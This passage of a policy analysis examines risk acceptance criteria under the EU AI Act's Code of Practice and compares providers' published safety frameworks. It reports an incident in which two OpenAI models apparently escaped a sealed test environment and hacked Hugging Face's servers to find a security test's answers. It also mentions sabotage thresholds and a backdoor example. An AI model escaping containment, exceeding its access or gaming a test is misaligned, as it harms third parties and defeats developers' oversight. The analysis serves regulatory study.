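Capability is only a proxy for risk, so the required safeguards would also have to vary with how a model is released. A public authority can set such requirements as easily as a company can.

### A numerical limit for society

A regulator could instead limit the probability of a given amount of harm and leave the tests to providers. HSE's figures give an idea of what this might look like. The COMAH guidance extends the limit for accidents with 50 deaths to other sizes by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths:

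maximum yearly frequency of N or more deaths = (50 ÷ 5,000) ÷ N = 0.01 ÷ N

The maximum frequency would then be 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with at least 1,000 deaths, and 1 in 100 million a year for one with a million deaths. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, so these figures are illustrations, not British policy on AI.

HSE's limit for individuals, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, makes sense for the neighbours of a factory but would be unsuitable for a technology that can affect everyone at once. If all 450 million people in the EU faced that risk, about 45,000 would die each year.

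A limit on risk to society would also have to cover all models together. If 20 models each had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing 1,000 deaths, the combined chance would be about 1 in 5,000. Aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem by dividing a total risk limit among 100 failure conditions. No AI provider can divide up a total limit alone, because it doesn't control how many competing models there are or how much risk their makers accept. This seems a better argument for public limits than companies' bad incentives, because it would hold even if every company were scrupulous.

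The obvious reply is that aviation had an accident record before it had a limit, while nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by AI. Canvey Island weakens this reply a little. Ministers there could decide what was tolerable on the basis of estimates, and elected politicians could do the same for AI. But engineers could base those estimates on long experience with tanks, pipes and chemicals. Society can decide how much risk it will accept without such data, but a provider needs the data to show that it is within the limit. (Whether anyone can estimate the risk from AI well enough is a separate question.)

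Koessler and colleagues also worry that a numerical limit would give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. For now, they recommend using such limits to inform decisions but not to determine them. A regulator would choose a tolerable risk, trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then work out the level of ability at which the risk exceeds that limit. Providers would test their models against that level. Society would still have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty.

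Experience with numerical limits does not guarantee that people use them well. The process industries have had such limits for many years, and *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticizes how companies there use them.

### Approval by the AI Office

Providers could keep writing their own criteria but would need the AI Office's approval before relying on them. Koessler and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which a company whose model exceeds a risk threshold must notify the regulator, and the regulator either can veto the company's decision or must give permission. Approval would partly answer the complaints about who sets the criteria and who judges whether they are met. The Office would not have to announce a number in advance, and its published decisions could gradually produce a common standard,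 much as HSE's recognition of good practice has done.

The Office would need enough experts. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the Office has more than 140 employees, of whom over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. If the Code covers 5 to 15 providers, that is roughly three to eight people per provider, and they also have other work. This might be enough to review a Framework once a year, but it would be barely enough if the Office also had to approve every large model before release.

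A more serious objection is that approval shifts responsibility. After an accident, a provider could point out that the AI Office had accepted its criteria, and the Office might be reluctant to admit it had been wrong. HSE's arrangement reduces this danger by leaving the operator with the duty to prevent accidents even after inspectors have accepted its report. An approval scheme for AI should likewise leave that duty with the provider.

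ALLAI proposes that providers releasing a model despite a systemic risk should show what public benefit it serves. This requirement could be added to any of these schemes, and it follows HSE's idea that people tolerate risks in return for benefits. But every provider can list impressive benefits, and a company is no better placed to weigh them for society than it is to weigh the risks. The requirement would therefore be useful mainly if a public body assessed the claimed benefits.

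### Internationally agreed red lines

Some dangers may warrant a ban that applies regardless of safeguards or benefits. HSE recognises that society may regard some consequences as too extreme "however small the likelihood". For AI, governments might agree that no company may release a model that copies itself to outside servers against its developers' instructions. Such a model could do damage far from where its developer is based, so a rule that applied only in the EU would give incomplete protection.

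Governments have so far promised less. Koessler and colleagues recount that at the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, governments said they intended to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". Sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds, with a similar exception for adequate mitigation. Such thresholds are conditions for going ahead rather than red lines, because a company may cross them if its safeguards are good enough.

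The main reply is that agreement would take too long. American and European aviation authorities announced in 1992 that they would harmonise their rules, but some differences on system safety remained in 2024. Their governments were allies, they had a shared accident record, and the industry wanted a single set of requirements. Governments competing over AI have less in common and may settle for wording vague enough to permit whatever their own companies are doing.

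Red lines could be easier to negotiate than a full set of standards, however, because governments would only have to agree on a few things that no company should do, not on probabilities or how to rank lesser risks. The difficulty would be deciding when a company has done one of them. A ban on models that "can escape human control" would leave that decision to whoever designs the test, which today is usually the provider.

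## The case that the Code asks for more than the AI Act requires

Some providers and trade bodies complain that the Code goes further than the AI Act. If that is true of the acceptability test, a company that declined to sign the Code, such as Meta, may not have to decide whether its risks are acceptable. A signatory that went ahead with a model whose risks were unacceptable would break its commitment under the Code but might not break the AI Act.

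### What industry objected to

Industry's comments on the drafts contained little criticism of the test itself. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to stay closer to the Act's scope. It opposed making providers report every six months on whether their safety measures were adequate and had been followed. It predicted that this would divert safety researchers into redundant paperwork, and preferred updates when a model's risk changed significantly.

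*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, from the same register, dealt more directly with the decision to proceed. Under that draft, a provider would have sent the AI Office an "adequacy assessment" four weeks after notifying it of a model, containing forecasts of the model's capabilities, its potential systemic risks and the plans for dealing with them. The paper objected that training would usually still be under way, so the assessment would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture" of the model's reliability.

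An unfinished model provides poor evidence about the finished one, but a provider deciding whether to continue training has nothing better than forecasts and early results. The paper proposed instead that providers apply their Frameworks throughout development and add safeguards if a significant risk appeared. Because a Framework contains the acceptance criteria, the paper's objection was to an extra report, not to the test. The drafters largely conceded, and under the final Code, providers need only the Framework at that stage.

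The same paper proposed removing harmful manipulation from the list of risks that every signatory must assess. It argued that manipulation depends heavily on how a company builds a model into a product, and is therefore especially hard to measure in the model alone. This objection does affect acceptance criteria, because a signatory must set measurable capability tiers for every risk on the list. The drafters kept manipulation on the list. METR's template leaves the manipulation tier blank, which suggests that industry's concern about measurement had some merit.

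Meta made a broader objection when it declined to sign the Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act, but he did not single out the acceptability test. xAI signed the chapter that contains the test, so it evidently found the test tolerable.

### Does "mitigate" mean "make acceptable"?

The legal argument against the test is stronger than these submissions suggest. Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but sets no limit on how much risk may remain. Article 9 sets one for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Providers of these systems must reduce the risks until what remains, from each hazard and overall, is "judged to be acceptable".

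The Code's test has the same structure, because a signatory must judge each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk. A critic can therefore argue that the Code's drafters took a test from one part of the Act and applied it to another, where the legislators had left it out. Lawyers often infer that legislators who use a phrase in one article and omit it from another meant the two to differ.

Suppose a provider's safeguards halve the yearly chance that its model causes a catastrophic cyberattack, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. This mitigates the risk in the ordinary sense of the word. If the provider's own limit is 1 in 10,000, the Code forbids it to proceed, but Article 55, read literally, does not.

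A critic could add that the Act lets the Commission ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Perhaps the legislators wanted a public authority to decide when a model is too dangerous for the market, and providers only to reduce the risk. This argument should make industry uncomfortable, because it leads towards the public limits that ALLAI and others want.

The usual reply is that a duty to mitigate needs some level at which a provider has done enough. Otherwise, either any reduction would suffice, and a provider could comply by installing a filter that blocks 1% of harmful requests, or the Act would require every possible reduction, and no provider would ever finish. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) support this reply by stating that measures under Article 55 should be "effective, adequate, and proportionate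 to the systemic risks", since a measure can only be adequate relative to some level of risk. Article 56 also provides for codes of practice to cover the "management" of systemic risks, which normally includes deciding which risks to accept.

This reply shows that a provider needs a point at which it may stop adding safeguards, but it doesn't justify the Code's rule that a provider unable to reach that point must give up the model. "Proportionate" could support a more lenient rule, under which the provider takes every safety measure that has a reasonable cost and then sells the model with whatever risk is left. Britain's duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable would allow much the same if HSE did not combine it with an upper limit on risk.

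A better reply is that keeping a model off the market is itself a way to mitigate its risk. If filters, vetted access and better security are all inadequate, an adequate response has to include withholding the model. This is probably the right reading of Article 55 for extreme cases. The Act defines systemic risk partly by its effects on public health and society as a whole, and legislators are very unlikely to have meant to let a company sell a model it expected to cause a disaster just because it had made the disaster slightly less likely.

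Article 55 gives much less support to the details of the Code's test. It doesn't mention tiers, written criteria or safety margins, and it doesn't require a provider that is undecided about a risk to hold back. These measures are one way to comply. The Commission's finding that the Code is adequate means only that following the Code can be enough, not that the Act requires everything in it.

Meta could therefore comply without writing risk tiers, but its explanation of how it decides when it has mitigated a risk enough would probably resemble a set of acceptance criteria. The Commission can fine companies for infringing the Act, and a signatory that breaches the Code does not automatically infringe the Act. But if a signatory released a model after finding its risks unacceptable, the AI Office could use that finding as evidence that the company had not mitigated them adequately.

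### Development before a model is on the market

The Code applies the acceptability test to development as well as to marketing and use, and critics have firmer support in the Act's text on this point. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25 in the Act's preamble repeats this for research aimed at a product. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before marketing them.

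Other provisions suggest that the Act does cover a model's development. Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, and under recital 114, providers should take appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". In the Commission's guidelines, the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously from then on. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

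The recitals cannot settle the matter, since there is one on each side. They also have limited force. As Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes, the Court lets a recital cast light on a rule but not override it. (The industry paper on the second draft had a similar complaint about the copyright chapter, where it accused the drafters of treating recitals as enforceable duties.)

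One possible reading reconciles the articles: a provider has no obligations until launch, but must then deal with any dangers that development left in the model. For example, someone might have tampered with the training data so that the model behaves badly when a prompt contains a certain phrase. This reading gives "the development" in Article 55 some meaning and leaves the exemption intact.

The argument that the Act's duties begin only once a model is on the market fits less well with Article 52. According to the guidelines, a provider may have to notify the Commission of a model before training is complete, so the Act imposes at least one duty before a model reaches the market. But notification is a much lighter duty than risk management, and requiring one that early does not prove that the Act also requires the other.

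A second possibility is that the duties cover the whole life of any model that eventually reaches the market. A company that intends to sell a model would then have to manage its risks from the start of pre-training or be in breach on launch day. This compromise is attractive, but it has the perverse result that the duties would never apply to a model that the company shelved because it proved too dangerous in testing.

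The Commission's position is broader. It told Tech Policy Press that the duties run from the start of pre-training until a model is retired (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). This would cover the shelved model, but the exemption would then apply to little except small experiments before the main training run.

The exemption may also end earlier than a company expects, because a model can count as on the market before anyone outside the company can use it. According to the guidelines, this happens when a company uses a model in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that runs its customer service on an unreleased model might therefore already have all the duties.

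Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, goes further and argues that Article 2(8) covers only the time before any deployment, internal or external. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own AI system and put that system into service. He adds that if internal use fell outside the Act, the most capable models could be exempt from rules that apply to weaker systems. He still considers the question open, and finds it unclear whether the exemption covers all of experimentation, pre-training and later training or only some of it.

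### The Hugging Face break-in

The exemption became a practical problem in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's servers. They were looking for the answers to a security test, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue*. OpenAI said it had neither instructed nor foreseen this and had learned of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed the incident, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026).

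The testing harmed another company, although no customer had used the unreleased model. A careful launch decision would have come too late to prevent this. OpenAI would have had to ask before the test whether running it was acceptable, given what the models could do and how well the environment could contain them. The Code requires signatories to ask this because Measure 4.2 covers development. Whether the Act also requires it depends on the exemption.

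Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He considered it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Anselm Küsters, of the think tank CEP, sees a similar gap in the duty to report serious incidents. He called it structural because companies run their most demanding tests before launch (Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*). He pointed out that accident investigators in aviation cover test flights as well as certified aircraft.

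Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, disagrees with this conclusion. He told the news service MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is a good reason to want the Act to apply, but he does not identify a provision that makes it apply. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts still disagree about how far the AI Office's powers extend to unreleased models. He described the Act as product legislation, which makes it awkward to apply to something nobody has yet supplied.

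The exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* describes this as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, to gather data and check that a system conforms to the rules. The agents' accidental break-in does not fit that description, even though it happened in the real world.

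A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. But a model can affect a market without being placed on it. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face. The compromise would also do little for prevention, because a company with a badly secured test environment would face no enforcement until a model escaped.

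The Commission has two stronger arguments. It told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might itself count as placing the model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. It could also consider separately the two OpenAI models, which Faegre Drinker identifies as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market when the test took place, Article 2(8) would not exempt its testing, because the exemption covers only activity before a model is placed on the market. OpenAI would then have had to assess and mitigate at least that model's systemic risks, including any that arose in a test.

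The Commission seems ready to defend a broad reading. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it is preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment despite the exemption. Soares also reported that, according to the Commission, OpenAI had failed to submit a report required by the Act on an earlier escape from testing, in May.

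Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to clarify how it interprets the exemption, and thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covers models that escape from testing. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, suggested to Soares that regulators could examine whether companies are keeping the promises they made in the Code. The AI Office can ask OpenAI and Anthropic, as signatories, how they judged the risks of these tests to be acceptable. But if the Court of Justice eventually reads the exemption broadly, the Office could not fine them for a bad answer about a model that was still exempt.

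## Whether criteria written by providers constrain them

The case for leaving the criteria to providers depends on companies following their own rules even when doing so becomes expensive. Outsiders have to check whether they do so mainly by looking at the safety policies that companies publish voluntarily, because only the AI Office receives signatories' full Frameworks. A company's confidential criteria could be stricter or looser than its public ones.

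Anthropic openly keeps two documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements and a Responsible Scaling Policy that sets out what it thinks best practice should be. Anthropic's description of the compliance framework lists tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control, but does not mention harmful manipulation, the fourth risk that the Code specifies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none for cyber-attacks. This helps explain why the policy did not require Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview when it did so over the model's hacking abilities.

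Other signatories have also published policies. OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, compares twelve such policies, including those of Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Mistral AI had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish one but had not done so by the time of the comparison.

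### Tiers for biological weapons

Biological weapons are a good test of whether providers' own criteria constrain them, because the leading companies all have a tier for these weapons. xAI instead describes how much harm it wants to avoid.

| Company and version | Tier | How the company measures it | Safeguards | If they are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4, known weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | No fixed test; the company argues its case | Filters, access controls, monitoring for new attacks, protection of the weights | No automatic stop; Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |
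| Anthropic 3.4, novel weapons | A model can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need for a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | As above | The same protections or stronger, covering more uses | As above |
| OpenAI 2, "High" | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Capability tests, with few details in the policy | Protection of the weights; safeguards against misuse before outside release | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
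| Google DeepMind 3.0, with security changes from 3.1 | "Uplift in reference scenarios" that could cause severe harm | Early-warning tests and an overall assessment | Case-by-case safeguards; stronger security against insiders and well-funded groups | A governance body decides whether the risk is acceptable |
| xAI, August 2025 | Weapons attacks causing over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No specific capability threshold | Few specified in advance | No stated condition for halting development |

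None of the tiers contains a test score, so two careful companies could test the same model and disagree about whether its help was "significant" or "meaningful". Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the twelve companies did little or nothing to quantify their thresholds.

Anthropic's reason is that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In October 2024, it had already stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they might miss new dangers or be too strict. This is a fair account of the science, but without tests specified in advance, an outsider can rarely show that the company has broken its rule.

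The biological tiers have nevertheless changed what companies do. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decided that a model might have reached its tier and added safeguards without waiting for proof. The safeguards include filters that also block some legitimate scientists, and Anthropic has had to build a system of exemptions for trusted users. This is the best public evidence that criteria written by providers can constrain them, but it covers only a risk for which the companies had suitable safeguards and could still release their models.

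Anthropic's tier for novel weapons is less encouraging, because the company promises less than it recommends. It recommends that the whole industry protect models in this tier well enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal them, which it likens to Security Level 4, a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND. For itself, it promises protections "at least as strong" as those it already uses for the lower tier. Anthropic says its recommendations are what it would take to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", but that it cannot commit to following them on its own. Under the Code, it would have to explain why the weaker protections still ensure that the risk is acceptable.

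### The published policies against Measure 4.1

Measure 4.1 requires a tier that the provider's model has not reached. OpenAI meets this for biological risk if its models have reached "High" but not "Critical", the higher of its two tiers. For cyber-attacks, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) states that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical. Version 2 has no higher tier, so if Astra has reached Critical, OpenAI needs a new cyber tier to satisfy the Code.

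OpenAI deserves credit for announcing this before the model's release. But a tier also needs defined safeguards, and according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of version 2, OpenAI had not yet specified them for the Critical level. It had promised only that the safeguards would be sufficient and that it would require them during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore had to work out what "sufficient" meant when it already had a model that might be at that level and a commercial interest in releasing it.

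Anthropic has become less specific about safety margins. Its first policy had a sixfold "scaling buffer" between a model and the next threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect the test results, because it did not think the science could support a precise figure. Anthropic (2026) admits in the version history on its website that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

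A company can also build in a margin without a number by treating a tier as reached whenever it cannot rule that out, as OpenAI did with Astra. Anthropic was less strict in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. It conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, which covered much of what the threshold would have required.

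The policies are also vague about overall risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, must contain an overall assessment, but the policy has no rule for combining separate risks. The reports must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, whereas Measure 4.1 of the Code does not mention benefits. A model with a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe could pass Anthropic's test if it was likely to cure enough diseases. Under the Code, a signatory would first have to explain why 1 in 500 was acceptable. Stelling and colleagues report that Google DeepMind assesses risk "holistically" and balances safety with innovation, without specifying how.

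Finally, a provider must justify why its criteria ensure that risk is acceptable. None of the twelve companies had explained in advance why its safeguards at a given threshold would keep the remaining risk within a stated limit. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misalignment exploratory and wrote that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". Every signatory must have such criteria for loss of control, and misalignment is a main source of that risk.

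OpenAI leaves a different gap. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company handles persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These safeguards may be sensible, but they are not capability tiers for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind was the only company in SaferAI's comparison to cover all four of the Code's specified risks.

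Because of these gaps, the voluntary policies, which some providers regard as the origin of the Code's approach, would not satisfy Measure 4.1 if a company submitted them to the AI Office unchanged. The companies may still be complying with the Code, because their confidential Frameworks may fill the gaps.

### Competitors and added risk

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all left themselves room to relax a rule when a rival ignores it, so how much the rule constrains them depends on what the rival does.

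OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, allowed the company to justify a release partly by how little risk it would add compared with competitors' models.

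Anthropic went furthest in February 2026, when it removed the general promise to pause from its policy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and earlier versions, the company had promised not to train or deploy a model capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing if adequate safeguards were not ready. Version 2.2 already had a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones.

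Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model past its threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show the risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is probably when a company would feel the most pressure to cut corners.

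A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one gains customers and influence, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic also made the exception harder to use. If the risk from other companies' models plays a major part in a decision to proceed, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must approve the Risk Report. The company must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

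If every company counts only the risk its own model adds, the risk their models create together can go uncounted. Suppose five companies sell models that are equally useful to a terrorist group, and the group has a 1% yearly chance of success if at least one model is available and no chance otherwise. Withdrawing any one model leaves the chance at 1%, because the group would use another. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its model adds no risk, although the five models together create all of it.

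| Models on the market | Yearly chance of an attack | Risk added by the last model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| One | 1% | 1 percentage point |
| Two | 1% | None |
| Five | 1% | None |

Measure 4.1 does not mention competitors. A provider might argue that a risk its model does not increase is acceptable, but it would have to explain why the same argument, made by all five companies, would not make a 1% chance of an attack acceptable. Competitor clauses are also harder to excuse under the Code, because every signatory has promised to stop when its risks are unacceptable. They are easier to excuse when the rival has not signed, as is the case with DeepSeek.

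Anthropic, which has done the most to develop voluntary criteria, thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers' safety arguments were adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. In both respects, it agrees with much of the case for public criteria.

### Thresholds that moved

The clearest sign that a provider's criteria constrain it only weakly would be a threshold that it raised or removed after one of its models had passed it. xAI comes closest to this. Its draft policy of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber-attacks, as Stelling and colleagues note, and in August it published a final version without them. The final version also replaced firm wording with "may" in several statements and dropped a commitment to have outsiders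 test the company's safeguards. xAI could answer that a draft is not binding.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind merged two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into a single, less precise one. It also removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for AI research, which now refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". But it tightened the policy in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a new set of lower levels that prompt an assessment before a risk becomes critical, and higher security requirements for misuse.

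Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the easiest to follow, because the company publishes its old versions and explains its changes.

| Date | Change or finding |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Version 2.0 adds a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Version 2.1 splits it in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress |
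| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic finds that Claude Opus 4.6 has not crossed the lower threshold, but that this is increasingly hard to establish |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 replaces both with a single threshold, under which AI would compress two years of progress into one |
| 2 April 2026 | Version 3.1 clarifies that this means twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers |
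| 8 July 2026 | Version 3.4 clarifies that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic states that it has met the threshold, based on expected effects |

The important change came on 24 February, two weeks after Anthropic had found it hard to show that its best model could not do the work of an entry-level researcher. In version 3.4, a model meets the criterion only if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress in some other way.

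Anthropic moved the threshold before acknowledging that any model had reached it. But by then it had learned that its models were getting close, and fixing criteria in advance is supposed to prevent such knowledge from influencing them. However, the new policy still covers part of the danger that the old, lower threshold addressed. It has a separate threshold for misaligned systems in important roles, which applies once it is plausible that such a system could carry out serious sabotage. Stelling and colleagues also credit Anthropic with explaining its rewrite at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do for their changes.

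Anthropic once promised to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed a model at the current one. It dropped this promise in March 2025, less than two months before it released Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the change, which the company had recorded in a marked-up version of the policy but not highlighted on its web page. The Code requires providers to define a risk tier that the model has not reached, which would have prevented part of this change.

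### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

The threshold that Anthropic met in November depends on an unusual calculation. Suppose that AI developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and become three times as efficient at using it. Together, these make a ninefold improvement in what Anthropic calls effective scale. Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two such years in one:

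9 × 9 = 81

An 18-fold improvement would therefore not be enough. The company must also find it plausible that automating research is a substantial cause and that the trend will lead to further acceleration. It compares the rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research.

The wording covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

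Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

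METR's estimate is close enough to the threshold to make the August report look like a serious error, though it does not by itself show that Anthropic had already observed the doubling described in its policy. Well-specified tasks are only part of what a model can do, and the two comparisons use different starting points. A company that relies on its own criteria also relies on its own measurements, and here an outsider with access to the same kind of data reached a more worrying conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up their research, so the public cannot check the estimate in detail.

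Acting on expected effects is more cautious than waiting for observed ones, and it fits the Code's duty to respond to risks that will soon become unacceptable. But if a company's expectations are enough to meet a threshold, nobody can point to a test result that should have made the company act earlier.

It is also unclear how much the finding obliges Anthropic to do. The policy lists security research projects, detailed logging of AI development, better testing of safeguards and more thorough checks for misaligned behaviour. The company had launched the security projects by April, so the threshold had prompted some preparation well before Anthropic met it. An outside review becomes compulsory if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out information that safety researchers would consider important. But this duty depends on a finding about a particular model, and Anthropic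 based its statement on models it does not yet have. The promises to delay also depend on what competitors are doing. (Its decision later that month to postpone training went beyond these promises, as far as its public explanation shows.)

Under Measure 4.1, Anthropic may have to add a higher tier for automated research to its compliance framework, depending on whether the statement describes observed or expected effects. Version 3.4 has no threshold for automated research above the current one. If an existing model has reached that threshold, Anthropic would need another tier, but if only future models will reach it, the current tier still counts as unreached.

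### Independent ratings

SaferAI's ratings are the most detailed public comparison of what companies have promised. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve policies on 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion that a company did not mention scored 0%, and one that it met to the highest standard scored 100%. Four areas carried equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them against limits, treating them with safeguards, and governance. These are the results for seven companies that have signed the Code or its safety chapter:

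| Signatory | Overall | Analysis and limits | Safeguards | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 28% | 24% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

The scores are low partly because SaferAI compared a young industry with some of the most carefully regulated ones. The scores also measure what companies published rather than what they did. A company could score well with a clear threshold that was far too high, or badly with strict rules it had not published. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

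The column on analysis and limits is closest to Measure 4.1. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 51% overall but only 28% on analysis and limits. No company had described how it decided what level of risk to tolerate, and none had expressed its limit as a combination of probability and severity. The Code's drafters hoped that providers would learn from one another's methods, but there was very little to learn from on risk limits.

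A clear procedure for deciding whether to proceed does little to constrain a company if the limit it applies is vague, as Microsoft and Amazon illustrate. Both scored 75% for their procedures. Amazon's evaluators must report any model that exceeds a critical threshold to senior managers, including the chief security officer. The final decision also usually rests with people responsible for the company's commercial success. At OpenAI, the leadership may accept the remaining risk, but a board committee can reverse its decision.

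Other raters have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. SaferAI considered only written policies, while other ratings also count safety research and published test results. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an AI Safety Index, has compared companies' policies with the Code itself. Its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) uses the Code's rules on decisions and responsibilities, and its *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) uses the rules on safeguards. This is a better way to judge signatories because it measures them against commitments they have made. The differences between rankings suggest that ratings are more useful for finding missing commitments than for deciding which company is safest.

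### A minimal compliant text

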